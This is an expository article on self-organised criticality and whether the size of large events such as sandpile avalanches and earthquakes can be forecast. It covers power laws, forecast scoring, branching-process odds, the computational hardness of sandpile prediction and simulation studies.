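# Self-organised criticality and whether the size of large events can be forecast

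## What self-organised criticality is and what is claimed about large events

Self-organised criticality (SOC) is a theory in statistical physics about systems that take on load slowly and shed it in sudden bursts. According to the theory, many such systems move on their own into a state where a small disturbance can set off a burst of any size, from one local failure to a collapse across the whole system. The Danish physicist Per Bak proposed it in 1987 with Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, his colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and Pruessner, in *The Physics of Fractals*, dates the field from their paper. Researchers have since applied the idea to earthquakes, solar flares, ecosystems, evolution and neurons. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) counted more than 6,600 citations of the founding work.

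In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) originally wanted to explain why things as different as electrical resistors and the flow of the Nile show slow, irregular fluctuations, known as 1/f noise, and why coastlines and mountains have fractal shapes. The conclusion about forecasting came later, when the theory was applied to earthquakes. In *Earthquakes as a self-organized critical phenomena*, Bak and Tang (1989) argued that the size of an earthquake is unpredictable because its course depends crucially on minor details of the Earth's crust. Physicists and seismologists have argued over that conclusion ever since.

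### The sandpile

The theory's standard example is a computer model, known from its inventors' initials as the BTW model. It consists of a square grid on which every site holds some number of grains. The computer adds one grain to a site chosen at random. If the site now holds four grains, it topples, losing all four and sending one to each of its four neighbours. A site on the edge has fewer than four neighbours, and the grains it would have sent to the missing ones leave the grid. Any neighbour that reaches four grains also topples, and this continues until every site holds three or fewer. The computer adds the next grain only after the toppling stops, so loading is slow compared with release. All the topplings that follow a single added grain make up one avalanche, and the avalanche's size is the number of topplings.

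The word "sand" is partly figurative. In the 1987 paper, the number at each site stands for the local slope of a pile, or for the force on one pendulum in an array connected by springs. A real heap of sand is unlikely to follow the rule closely.

A three-by-three grid is small enough to work through by hand. Each site starts with three grains, 27 in all, and one more is dropped on the centre.

| Step | Sites that topple | Topplings | Grains that leave the grid |
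|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the centre | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | the four edge-centre sites | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | the centre again, and the four corners | 5 | 8 |
| Total | | 10 | 12 |

Suppose the four edge-centre sites each start with two grains instead of three, and a grain again lands on the centre site, which still holds three. The centre topples and its neighbours rise from two grains to three, so the avalanche ends after one toppling with no grains lost. If any one of those neighbours starts with three grains, the avalanche again runs to 10 topplings, so a single extra grain next to the centre changes the avalanche's size from 1 to 10.

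Once the grain has landed, the rule leaves nothing to chance, so anyone who can see all nine sites can work out the avalanche's size beforehand by hand. Knowing only the total number of grains is not enough. The grid with a single edge-centre site restored holds 24 grains, but so does a grid with an empty centre and three grains on every other site, where a grain dropped on the centre topples nothing.

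### Criticality, and what "self-organised" adds

Physicists took the word "critical" from the study of phase transitions. An iron magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. Well away from that temperature, the patches of atoms that line up together have a typical size. At that temperature, there are patches of every size, and a change in one place can affect atoms far away. Ordinarily an experimenter has to adjust a system very carefully to bring it to such a point. Watkins and colleagues cite work in which the experimenters tuned the temperature in zero gravity. A state that needs such careful adjustment should be rare in nature.

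In the sandpile, the average number of grains per site acts roughly like temperature, except that the pile's own dynamics set it. When the grid is sparse, avalanches die out quickly and few grains reach the edge, so the average rises. When the grid is crowded, avalanches run far and carry grains over the edge, so the average falls. Watkins and colleagues report that this feedback has been suggested as the core of SOC, but they add in a footnote that the explanation works equally well with cause and effect swapped. On larger grids, the average fluctuates less and settles closer to a single value.

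In their follow-up paper, *Self-organized criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) gave evidence that the pile reaches this state from different starting points. They began one set of runs with every site over its threshold and let the grid collapse until it was still. They began another with a flat grid and loaded it one unit at a time. On a grid of 50 by 50 sites, the two sets gave indistinguishable distributions of avalanche sizes. Removing a tenth of the links between neighbours on a smaller grid made no difference that they could detect. The critical state is called "self-organised" because it is an attractor, meaning that the system returns to it by its own dynamics.

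The worked example had three grains on every site. A one-dimensional pile settles into the equivalent state, and every added grain then runs down to the end. In two dimensions this state cannot last, because a toppling site has several neighbours on the brink and the disturbance spreads through the whole grid. Bak and colleagues argued that these large disturbances leave behind sites with fewer grains, which are further below the threshold. The pile comes to rest when there are just enough of these sites to stop a disturbance from travelling without limit.

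"Critical" has more than one meaning in this literature, as Watkins and colleagues complain. It can refer to the threshold at a single site, to the special value of the average load, or, as in "self-organised criticality", to the state with correlations on all scales. None of these meanings implies that a collapse is imminent, and in the critical state most grains that land set off little or nothing.

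### Power laws and the cut-off

Bak and Chen (1995), in *Fractal Dynamics of Earthquakes*, explain the sizes of avalanches by describing them as chain reactions. A falling grain may stop, keep going, or set two or more others moving. If each failure causes on average fewer than one further failure, chains die out at some typical length. If each causes more than one, a chain that gets started tends to grow until it reaches the edge of the grid. In the critical case, each failure causes on average exactly one more, and chains have no typical length.

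The balance between sand added and sand lost pushes the pile towards that case. Over the long run one grain must leave for each grain added, and grains travel only by toppling. On a bigger grid they have farther to go, so the average avalanche must also be bigger, growing roughly as the square of the grid's side. This rules out avalanches that keep one typical size however large the grid becomes, but it does not prove any particular distribution of sizes.

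Bak and colleagues found that avalanche sizes in their simulations followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the size by a fixed factor divides the frequency by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. They tripped single sites on a 50 by 50 grid, counted how many sites each resulting avalanche reached, and averaged over 200 grids. The frequency of size *s* was proportional to *s* raised to the power −0.98. Avalanches of size 10 were therefore nearly ten times rarer than those of size 1, and those of size 100 nearly ten times rarer again. In three dimensions the exponent was −1.35, which makes a tenfold larger avalanche about 22 times rarer. Under a power law, frequency falls slowly enough with size that very large events remain a practical concern. The frequency of human heights falls much faster, so people two metres tall are uncommon and people four metres tall do not exist.

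Real power laws hold only up to a certain size, called the cut-off. In the 1988 simulations, avalanches above the cut-off were rarer than the power law implies because the grid was finite. The cut-off was near 200 on the 50 by 50 grid and near 70 on a 20 by 20 grid. *Predictability of Self-Organizing Systems* defines a system as SOC if the cut-off is set by the system's size. If something else sets it, such as a fixed length in the material, the system may show a power law over some range without being critical.

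The tail is even heavier on a two-dimensional grid with no edge. Mathematicians had already shown that the average radius of avalanches on such a grid is infinite, and Bou-Rabee (2026) proved in *Sandpile Avalanches in Two Dimensions Are Finite* that each avalanche still ends with probability 1.

There are two reasons for caution about power laws as evidence. First, the early simulations covered only about a factor of 100 in size, and later numerical work cited by Bou-Rabee suggests that the number of topplings in the two-dimensional BTW model does not follow a single exponent, though the number of distinct sites that topple seems to. Second, many mechanisms unrelated to SOC also produce power laws. Watkins and colleagues call the idea that SOC causes all power laws plainly wrong, and say that to their knowledge Bak never claimed this, though readers of his popular book could easily have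 inferred it.

### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Seismologists had a power law of their own long before the sandpile. The Gutenberg–Richter law states that

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

where *N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more in some region and period. The constant *a* measures how active the region is, and *b* how fast the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Bak and Chen put *b* between 0.8 and 1.2. Take *b* = 1 and a region with *a* = 6 for a period of one year. It has 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, 10 of magnitude 5 or more and one of magnitude 6 or more. Magnitude 7 or more comes once in ten years on average, and magnitude 8 or more once in a hundred. The exact value of *b* matters a good deal over several steps: between magnitudes 4 and 7 the numbers fall by a factor of about 250 if *b* is 0.8 and about 4,000 if it is 1.2.

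This relation is a power law because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Each increase of one in magnitude multiplies the seismic moment, a physical measure of an earthquake's size, by about 32. With *b* = 1, earthquakes with 32 times the moment are ten times rarer. Each band of one magnitude therefore contributes about three times as much total moment as the band below it, so a handful of great earthquakes account for most of the movement of the plates.

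The same arithmetic shows that the law must fail at some large magnitude, because otherwise the total would have no limit, and the plates supply only limited motion. Bak and Chen saw no reason why the law should not continue to magnitudes 8, 9 and 10 if earthquakes were observed over geological time. In their 1997 article *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, Geller, Jackson and colleagues also took the SOC view, but they fitted the world's earthquakes from 1977 to mid-1996 with a power law that tapers off at the largest magnitudes, which is the sounder assumption.

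### Readiness, growth and frequency

Talk of "predicting large events" runs together three questions, and an answer to one may say little about the others.

Readiness is whether a system that is still at rest can produce a large event now. On the small grid, this depends on whether at least one edge-centre site holds three grains when the centre is full. Growth is about how far an event already under way will go. On the grid, the question is whether the avalanche will stop after the centre topples or go on to ten topplings. For an earthquake, it is whether the first seconds of shaking reveal how far the rupture will run. Frequency is how often large events occur over the long run, which the Gutenberg–Richter law describes for earthquakes without reference to any particular date.

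We can know how often large events occur without knowing anything about whether a system is ready to produce one. Shuffling the dates in an earthquake catalogue would leave the Gutenberg–Richter law unchanged but remove any warning signs in the order of events. We can also know that a forest is dry without knowing whether the next spark will burn one tree or ten thousand.

The strong claim made in the name of SOC is that nobody can know the final size of an event before it ends. People often express this by saying that an earthquake cannot "know" how large it will become. In a 1997 opinion piece published by the Seismological Society of America, Geller wrote that how large an earthquake grows after it starts depends on "a myriad of fine and unmeasurable details" across a large volume of the Earth. Bak and Chen called the forecasting of individual earthquakes "quite impossible, since accurate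 global information is needed".

The reason they give is a lack of information, and the worked example supports this, since full knowledge of the grid determines how large an event will be. The claim therefore also assumes that no coarser information is enough. If a measurable quantity, such as the total load or its distribution, contains a useful part of the missing detail, the size of an event may be partly predictable even in a truly critical system.

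A weaker claim is that large events have no reliable precursor, meaning no observable change beforehand that could be used to forecast them. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) describes the reasoning behind this claim. Because small and large earthquakes follow the same power law, people inferred that both begin and rupture in the same way, so a large one would have nothing distinctive to detect in advance. The claim still allows for forecasting how large a rupture will grow once it has started, because its first few seconds might reveal its size even if there was no sign the day before.

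A still weaker claim is that large events can be forecast only as probabilities. Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, thought that apparently any small shock can grow into a large event and that an earthquake likely has no preparatory stage. Yet he also held that the clustering of earthquakes in time allows an estimate of the rate of future ones. Geller and colleagues, despite their blunt title, endorsed statistical estimates for a region over 30 to 100 years as a basis for building design. Stated this loosely, the claim is hard to dispute and excludes little, since a 90 per cent chance of a large earthquake next week would also be "only a probability". The important question is how far the probabilities can rise above the long-run average, and how precisely in time and place. SOC does not determine the answer. *Comment on "Do Earthquakes Exhibit Self-Organized Criticality?"*,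 which comes from within the field, says that the concept does not exclude prediction any more than chaos does.

### How to score a yes-or-no forecast

Suppose that before each grain falls, a forecaster either raises an alarm for a large avalanche or does not. The miss rate is the fraction of large events that came without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of quiet moments that had an alarm. Some researchers add the two rates into a single error, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster. A forecaster who always raises the alarm has a miss rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1, and one who never raises it has the reverse. Both have an error of 1, as does, on average, anyone who raises alarms at random.

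Most methods produce a score, such as the density of grains, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more events but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Deluca, Moloney and Corral (2014), in *Data-Driven Prediction of Thresholded Time Series of Rainfall and SOC models*, used such curves to judge forecasts in a sandpile and in rainfall records.

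The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses it to one number with a simple meaning. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen pre-event state above a randomly chosen quiet one, with ties counting half:

AUC = Pr(*r*⁺ > *r*⁻) + ½ Pr(*r*⁺ = *r*⁻)

Here *r*⁺ is the score of the pre-event state and *r*⁻ is the score of the quiet one. If two pre-event states score 0.9 and 0.6, and three quiet states score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the pre-event state scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

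None of these measures accounts for how rare the event is, which is convenient for comparing methods but can badly mislead anyone who has to act on an alarm. In *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026) forecast extreme avalanches in the Manna model, a sandpile in which toppling grains move to randomly chosen neighbours. On their largest grid, the density of grains alone gave an AUC of about 0.97, and the two error rates summed to 0.174. But there were only 1,309 extreme avalanches in 500 million steps, or about one every 382,000 steps.

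Suppose for illustration that the error divides evenly, so that the alarm catches 91.3 per cent of extremes and goes off at 8.7 per cent of quiet steps. It is then right about 1,200 times and wrong about 43.5 million times. The same alarm would look very different if the events were more common:

| How common the event is | Share of alarms that prove right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
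| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 382,000 | 0.003% |

Counting every step separately is somewhat harsh, because one added grain hardly changes the density, so alarms come in long runs. If the forecast is treated as a state of alert, the alert is on for about 9 per cent of the time and covers about 91 per cent of the extreme avalanches. That is strong evidence about the system's readiness for an extreme avalanche, and it could justify cheap precautions. Geller and colleagues used "prediction" much more strictly, to mean a stated time, place and magnitude, with few enough false alarms and failures to justify the cost of responding. For half of the alarms in the Manna example to be correct at the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.7 per cent to about 2.4 in a million.

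## Theory: why Bak held that a large event needs no special cause

Bak's argument has four premises: the system is in the critical state, events of every size start from the same kind of small disturbance, how far an event spreads depends on details scattered across the whole system, and nobody can measure those details. If all four hold, an observer who sees an event begin cannot tell how large it will become. Bak and Tang made this argument for earthquakes in 1989, and in the 1990s Bak and the physicist Maya Paczuski applied it to mass extinctions, traffic jams and the brain.

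### The argument in Bak's own terms

Bak's evidence that the Earth's crust is critical was the Gutenberg–Richter law. He and Chen were struck that earthquakes follow a power law over eight powers of ten, since physicists seldom have data that follow one over more than three. They concluded that small and large earthquakes have essentially the same mechanism, because two mechanisms would be unlikely to produce one simple law. To illustrate how a system returns to the critical state, they imagined putting snow screens on a slope. Avalanches would become fewer and smaller for a while, but the slope would then adjust and become critical again.

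Bak's claim about triggers contradicted the common assumption that a bigger impact produces a stronger response, which Paczuski and Bak (1999), in *Self-organization of complex systems*, called linear thinking. A palaeontologist who thinks this way sees a mass extinction and looks for a meteorite or a volcano. They argued that large earthquakes happen without a meteorite impact and that mass extinctions may not need one either, because the loss of one species can bring down others that interact with it. Bak (1996), in *How Nature Works*, his book for general readers, described the critical state as one in which "anything can happen within well-defined statistical laws".

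The idea that an earthquake's size depends on scattered details came from a computer model of a fault. Blocks joined by springs sit on a rough surface. Each block sticks until the force on it passes a threshold, then slides and transfers force to its neighbours, which may slide in turn. Bak and Tang's published version adds force at random places. Bak and Chen instead loaded every block at the same slow rate, so the only randomness was in the starting arrangement. The earthquakes were still irregular, and the size of each one depended on "minor details far removed from the initial point of instability".

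Bak and Chen assumed that nobody can measure such details. This is hard to dispute for the Earth, because many ruptures start kilometres underground, where nobody can measure the stress at every point on a fault. But the assumption is about what instruments can measure, and the model gives no evidence for or against it.

Some seismologists rejected the premise that the crust is critical everywhere and at all times. Sykes, Shaw and Scholz (1999) argued in *Rethinking Earthquake Prediction* that a large earthquake lowers the stress around it to below the critical state. They thought long-term prediction might be possible for very active fault segments, though probably not more than one large earthquake ahead.

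### The odds that an avalanche keeps growing

We can estimate how likely a critical chain reaction is to grow by treating it as a branching process, in which each failure causes a random number of further failures. If a coin toss decides whether a failure causes two more or none, each failure causes one more on average.

An avalanche can be tracked by counting the failures still waiting to be dealt with. The count starts at 1. Each toss deals with one failure and adds either two new ones or none, so the count rises or falls by one with equal chance. The avalanche ends when the count reaches zero, and its size is the number of tosses. The count follows the same rules as the number of coins held by a gambler who starts with one coin, bets one on every toss and plays until broke.

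The game is fair, so the average holding over all gamblers, including the broke ones, stays at one coin. After *n* tosses, luck has typically moved a gambler up or down by about √*n* coins, so those who are still playing hold roughly √*n* each. The average can stay at one only if about one gambler in √*n* is still playing. An exact calculation gives the constant:

Pr(size ≥ *s*) ≈ 0.8 / √*s*

The chance that an avalanche which has reached size *n* goes on to 10*n* is the ratio of two such probabilities. The constant and *n* both cancel:

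Pr(size ≥ 10*n*, given size ≥ *n*) ≈ √*n* / √(10*n*) = 10^(−1/2) ≈ 0.32

The exact figures for the coin-toss model settle on this value quickly:

| Size reached | Share of all avalanches that reach it | Share of those that grow at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 32.3% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 31.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 31.6% |

An avalanche that has reached 1,000 failures is therefore no closer to its end, relative to its size, than one that has reached 10. Other branching rules change the constant 0.8 but keep the exponent of −1/2, provided that each failure still causes one more on average and the number it causes does not vary too much. Bou-Rabee cites a proof that sandpile avalanches on certain random trees have the same exponent.

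On a flat grid the odds are different, because an avalanche can return to sites that have already toppled. Bou-Rabee recounts a 1996 prediction for the two-dimensional BTW model, in which the chance that exactly *n* sites topple falls as *n* to the power −5/4. The chance that at least *n* topple then falls as *n* to the power −1/4, so an avalanche that has reached *n* sites will reach 10*n* about 56 per cent of the time. That figure is only a guide, because the prediction depends on an assumption that later simulations contradicted. With any power-law exponent, though, the chance of tenfold growth is the same at every size.

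The size so far still gives some information about the final size. The final size can't be smaller, and its likely range is proportional to the size so far. In the branching process, half of the avalanches that reach *n* stop before 4*n*. The middle 90 per cent stop between 1.1*n* and 400*n*, a range too wide for most purposes.

The average final size is infinite unless there is a cut-off. If every avalanche must stop at a maximum *L*, the average final size of those that reach *n* is about 2√(*nL*) − *n*. With a maximum of a million, this gives about 20,000 for an avalanche that has reached 100, and 190,000 for one that has reached 10,000. The odds no longer hold close to the maximum, since an avalanche that has reached a fifth of it cannot grow tenfold.

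Under the Gutenberg–Richter law with *b* = 1, one in ten of the earthquakes that reach a given magnitude grows at least one unit larger. Of those that reach magnitude 6, half stop before 6.3, one in ten reaches 7, and one in a hundred reaches 8. The chance of growing by another unit is about 16 per cent if *b* is 0.8 and 6 per cent if it is 1.2.

To compare this with the branching process, we have to convert magnitude into seismic moment. Each unit of magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32. With *b* = 1, an earthquake therefore has about a 22 per cent chance of growing tenfold in moment, somewhat less than the 32 per cent chance in the branching process.

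### What the odds leave out

These odds are averages over all events of a given size, and they hold whatever the mechanism. Every earthquake that reaches magnitude 7 first passes through magnitude 6, so the 10 per cent follows from counting final sizes.

A power law alone cannot show that small and large events start the same way. Even if each earthquake's final magnitude were fixed from its first instant, the magnitudes could still follow the Gutenberg–Richter law. One in ten of the earthquakes that reached magnitude 6 would still reach 7, but anyone who could read those magnitudes at the start would forecast every one correctly. Bak and Chen reasonably guessed that one law meant one mechanism, but that guess needs separate evidence.

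Large events are predictable to a degree even in some models with self-organised criticality. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) describes one, a sandpile model of earthquakes on a hierarchy of faults, in which patterns precede the large events.

Even in the branching process, where growth is pure chance, an observer can forecast the final size better by knowing how many failures are under way as well as how many have already happened. After 100 failures, the chance of reaching 1,000 is about 8 per cent if three more are under way and about 52 per cent if 21 are. The 32 per cent figure is an average over all such cases.

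In this model, no forecast can improve on one that uses the number of failures under way, because each later failure depends on a new coin toss. In a sandpile, as the small grid showed, nothing is random after the grain lands.

### The grain and the pile

The grain that sets off a large avalanche is no different from the earlier grains that set off nothing. The computer scientist Allen Downey, in LibreTexts' *SOC, causation, and prediction*, calls this grain the avalanche's proximate cause, and the structure and dynamics of the whole system its ultimate cause. The philosopher Peter Lipton, reviewing Bak's book in the London Review of Books (*Shifting Sands*), said that the avalanche is overdetermined, meaning that if this grain had not caused it, another would have.

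This is a good reason to think that a large avalanche needs no special trigger, but it may still need a special state of the pile. If the explanation lies in the pile, a forecaster should look there for a warning. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* describes the common view in the field as being that the state before a large event is "essentially identical" to the state before a small one, which cannot be literally true in the BTW model.

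Return to the three-by-three grid with two grains on each edge-centre site and three everywhere else, 23 grains in all. Wherever the next grain lands, at most one site topples. Now put one extra grain on the upper edge-centre site and try all nine landing sites again:

| Where the next grain lands | Topplings |
|---|---|
| Centre | 10 |
| Upper edge-centre site, or either upper corner | 9 |
| Either lower corner | 1 |
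| Any of the other three edge-centre sites | 0 |

Someone who knows this pile, but not where the next grain will land, can calculate that the chance of a collapse is four in nine. With one grain fewer in the pile, the chance is zero. Someone who also knows where the grain will land can predict the exact size of any collapse. The example also qualifies Lipton's point, since a grain landing on any of the other five sites would not have caused the collapse. A later grain might have caused one, but in a different pile.

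*Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (2026) studies how a person with this knowledge could control the pile to make the average avalanche as small as possible. It treats the size of an avalanche as a function of the pile and the site where the grain is added. "Abelian" means that the order in which unstable sites topple does not affect the final pile or the number of topplings.

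### How this differs from chaos

Missing information is one reason why a system with fixed rules can be hard to predict, and chaos is another. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present state grows exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀, it is about δ₀e^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby states move apart. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, derive from this how far ahead a forecast can reach before its error exceeds a tolerance Δ:

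*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Forecast length grows only with the logarithm of the instruments' accuracy, so large improvements in accuracy add little time. If λ is 1 per day and the starting error is a thousandth of the tolerance, the forecast lasts about 6.9 days. Instruments ten times as accurate extend it to only 9.2 days.

Bak and Chen tested their earthquake model for chaos. They took two copies of the system in the critical state, gave them slightly different forces and tracked the average difference per block. The difference grew as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential, so the Lyapunov exponent was zero. They called this "weak chaos" and considered earthquake prediction "less desperate" than prediction in a fully chaotic system.

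If the error grew in direct proportion to time, instruments ten times as accurate would make the forecast last ten times as long, instead of adding 2.3 days.

However, an average over many blocks can hide what matters for a single event. The Lyapunov exponent describes vanishingly small errors, but the smallest possible error in a sandpile is one grain. On the three-by-three grid, one grain made the difference between a single toppling and a collapse.

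Boffetta and colleagues mention, but set aside, a separate obstacle, which is that a system may have too many parts for anyone to handle the data needed to describe it. This is closer to what Bak meant when he said that a forecast needs global information. Physicists have overcome this obstacle before. Statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas from a few averages, without tracking each molecule. Experiments on models can settle whether a few averages are also enough to forecast large events in a pile, and *Predictability of Self-Organizing Systems* is one attempt to make such forecasts.

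### Whether a computer can outrun the pile

Some physicists have made a stronger claim, about calculation instead of measurement. Michael Creutz wrote in 1996 that nobody can predict the next avalanche "without actually running the experiment". Computer scientists have studied an exact version of this problem by asking whether a chosen site will ever topple, given a complete description of the pile.

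Formenti and Perrot (2019), in *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?*, show that a computer can always find the answer in polynomial time just by carrying out the topplings. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sites. The remaining question is whether there is a much faster way. The usual test is whether many processors working in parallel can finish in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the pile's size. Problems that pass this test belong to the class NC.

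P-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A fast parallel method for any one of them would yield one for all of them, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. If sandpile prediction is P-complete, a computer probably has to work through much of the avalanche in order, however many processors it has.

How hard it is to predict a sandpile depends on its dimension. Moore and Nilsson showed in 1999 that prediction is in NC for a one-dimensional pile and P-complete in three or more dimensions. They proved the second result by building logic circuits out of sand. A row of sites that are each one grain short of toppling acts as a wire, and a chain of topplings along it is a signal meaning "true". Where two wires meet, a site that needs one more grain to topple acts as an OR gate, because either signal topples it, and a site that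 needs two acts as an AND gate, because it topples only when both signals arrive. Predicting such a pile is as hard as working out the circuit's output.

A circuit of this kind also needs wires that cross without disturbing each other. In three dimensions, one wire can pass over another. The flat grid of the BTW model has no room for this, and Gajardo and Goles proved that no arrangement of grains on it lets two chains of topplings cross independently. Concha-Vega, Loubière and Perrot (2026), in *Non-Uniform and Weighted Crossing Gates in Two-Dimensional Sandpiles*, report that the two-dimensional problem is still open. They also show that crossings become possible under a different rule, in which each site has eight neighbours and sends more grains to some of them than to others.

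A different proof technique recently gave a result for a related model, the two-dimensional majority rule. Each cell has one of two states and at every step adopts the state of most of its four neighbours, keeping its own if they are tied. In 1997 Moore conjectured that a fast parallel algorithm exists for predicting the model. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, 2026) proves that there is none unless every polynomial-time problem has one. The proof uses circuits in which both "true" and "false" travel as signals, which can cross in the plane because they differ only in timing, with "false" arriving two steps later.

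The method does not carry over directly to sandpiles, because the order of topplings does not affect whether a site eventually topples. Timing would matter if the question were when a site topples. *Timed Prediction Problem for Sandpile Models* (2025) studies that question and says nobody yet knows whether it is harder or easier than the original.

These results support Bak's conclusion less than they might seem to. They concern the worst cases, including piles that a mathematician has arranged grain by grain to act as a computer, and don't show that typical piles are as hard to predict. P-completeness also doesn't rule out a method faster than simulation on a single processor. In *Sandpile Prediction on Undirected Graphs*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) calculate how often each site topples without following the individual topplings. The computing time grows in proportion to the number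 of sites on a one-dimensional pile, and slightly faster on a branching tree. For networks in general, they knew of no method faster than simulation.

Anyone with a complete simulated copy of the pile could forecast the size of an avalanche by running the copy before dropping the real grain. In the Earth, loading takes decades or centuries, which would leave plenty of time for the calculation, but nobody has the data to make such a copy of the Earth.

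### Avalanches on an infinite plane

In 2004 the mathematicians Athreya and Járai defined the critical pile on an infinite grid and asked whether a single grain could set off an avalanche that never ends. Járai and Redig proved in 2008 that this has probability zero in three or more dimensions. The question remained open for the plane until October 2026, when Bou-Rabee proved that avalanches end there too.

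The proof divides an avalanche into waves. In each wave, the starting site topples once, and the rest of the grid then settles while the starting site is prevented from toppling again. Each wave corresponds to a pair of branching trees on the grid, and mathematicians understand such trees well. Complete avalanches are harder to analyse because the expected number of waves grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Bou-Rabee avoided this problem by counting only certain pairs of successive waves and showing that a large avalanche usually contains such a pair.

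Bou-Rabee worked on the problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 models from late May to early October. Bou-Rabee had the idea of using pairs of waves. The models proposed ways to carry it out, tested them by listing every possible pile on small grids, and found counterexamples to several proposed routes. A version for the proof checker Lean accompanies the paper and assumes some standard results.

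The theorem also limits how often avalanches spread far. If the radius is the greatest distance at which any site topples, then

Pr(radius > *M*) ≤ *C* / (log(*M* + 2))^*a*

where *C* and *a* are fixed positive numbers that the theorem does not specify. This bound falls extremely slowly. Even if *a* were 1, halving it would mean roughly squaring the distance, for example from 1,000 sites to a million.

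The true probability is probably much smaller. The 1996 prediction implies that it falls as one over the square root of *M*, so quadrupling the distance would halve it. But that prediction assumed that each wave is smaller than the one before and lies inside it. In simulations in 1997, Paczuski and Boettcher found that the next wave is more often larger.

The theorem changes little for forecasting. It gives the chance of a far-reaching avalanche averaged over all critical piles, and so concerns how often large avalanches occur. It cannot be used to tell whether a particular pile is ready for one, or whether an avalanche that has begun will soon stop. It also sets no maximum size. Earthquake faults and forests are finite, so nobody doubted that their avalanches end.

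To predict whether an avalanche will spread beyond a given distance, a forecaster needs to know only the sites up to just past that distance, because grains farther away have no influence until the avalanche reaches them. The "global information" that Bak and Chen asked for is therefore necessary only when the event spans the whole system. Every avalanche on the plane ends, so a large enough known area around the starting site will contain nearly all of them.

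That area may still be very large. If the chance that an avalanche exceeds a radius *M* were exactly 1/√*M*, then covering 99 per cent of avalanches would take a radius of 10,000 sites. The forecaster would have to know the number of grains on about 400 million sites, and a mistake at any one of them could change the forecast.

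## Computer sandpiles: how well large avalanches can be forecast

Nobody can count the grains on 400 million sites of a real system, so physicists have tried to forecast large avalanches from much less information, such as a list of past avalanches or the total load. They test these forecasts on computer models, which can simulate hundreds of millions of grains and keep a complete record.

### Warning signs in model faults

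The physicists S. L. Pepke and J. M. Carlson tried this in 1994, in *Predictability of Self-Organizing Systems*, on four models that others had proposed as simplified earthquake faults. Two were the BTW sandpile and a chain of 8,192 blocks joined by springs and dragged slowly over a rough surface. The third, the Olami–Feder–Christensen (OFC) model, is a grid in which a failing site passes only part of its load to its neighbours, 80 per cent in most of their runs, and the rest disappears. In the fourth, the Chen–Bak–Obukhov model, a failing site spreads its load over the whole grid and then gets a new, random threshold.

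Pepke and Carlson forecast large events using only the catalogue of earlier events. They raised an alarm when a measure of recent activity crossed a threshold, and compared the share of large events caught with the share of time the alarm was on. Random alarms that are on for 20 per cent of the time catch 20 per cent of the events. Pepke and Carlson tested two measures, the number of recent events and the number of different sites that had recently failed at least once. The second gave better forecasts in every model.

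In the chain of blocks, alarms based on the number of different blocks caught 90 per cent of large events while covering only 8 per cent of the chain's space and time. The OFC model needed alarms for about 20 per cent of the time to catch as many. Forecasts for the sandpile and the Chen–Bak–Obukhov model beat chance by much less.

The warning sign in the chain was unusually high activity, while in the grid models it was mostly unusually low activity. A small event in the chain relieves very little stress, so the stretch where it happens is still close to slipping. In the grid models, a site that fails loses its load, so a region with no recent failures is more likely to be full.

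Pepke, Carlson and Shaw describe how a large event starts in the chain in *Prediction of large events on a dynamical model of a fault*. Slip that starts in a short stretch dies out when it meets blocks far from their threshold, while slip that starts in a longer stretch tends to keep travelling, so large and small events start differently in this model. With the settings of the 1994 simulations, their formula gives a dividing length of about 70 blocks. Small events even out the stress over shorter distances and so prepare a stretch long enough for a large event to start.

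Bak could have replied that the chain is not critical. Its large events are more common than the power law for its small ones implies, and their maximum size does not depend on the chain's length. The OFC result is harder to dismiss because the model's power law extended up to the size of the grid, though physicists disputed whether the model stays critical on much larger grids. The 1994 results for Bak's own sandpile largely supported his view.

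Pepke and Carlson noticed that the two less predictable models both conserve load, apart from losses at the edge, and both involve chance. When they made the OFC model conserve load too, its large events became harder to forecast but were still clearly easier to forecast than the sandpile's. This suggested that chance might explain the remaining difference. In the BTW model, only the site where each grain lands is random, but Boffetta and colleagues show that this alone rules out perfect forecasts. If a grain is equally likely to land on any of *V* sites, each grain adds ln *V* of new information. For a grid of 128 by 128 sites, that equals the information in 14 coin tosses.

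### The lull after a large avalanche

A large avalanche sends many grains over the edge, and another is unlikely until the grid has refilled. In 2009, Garber, Hallerberg and Kantz used this to forecast extreme avalanches, lowering the estimated chance of one whenever another had happened recently. Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, reports that the method depends on the finite size of the grid and loses its value in the large-system limit. *Prediction of extreme events in the OFC model on a small world network* (2010) reached the same conclusion for an OFC model with some long-distance links. In systems of finite size, the lull after a large event made later ones partly predictable, and the largest were the easiest to predict.

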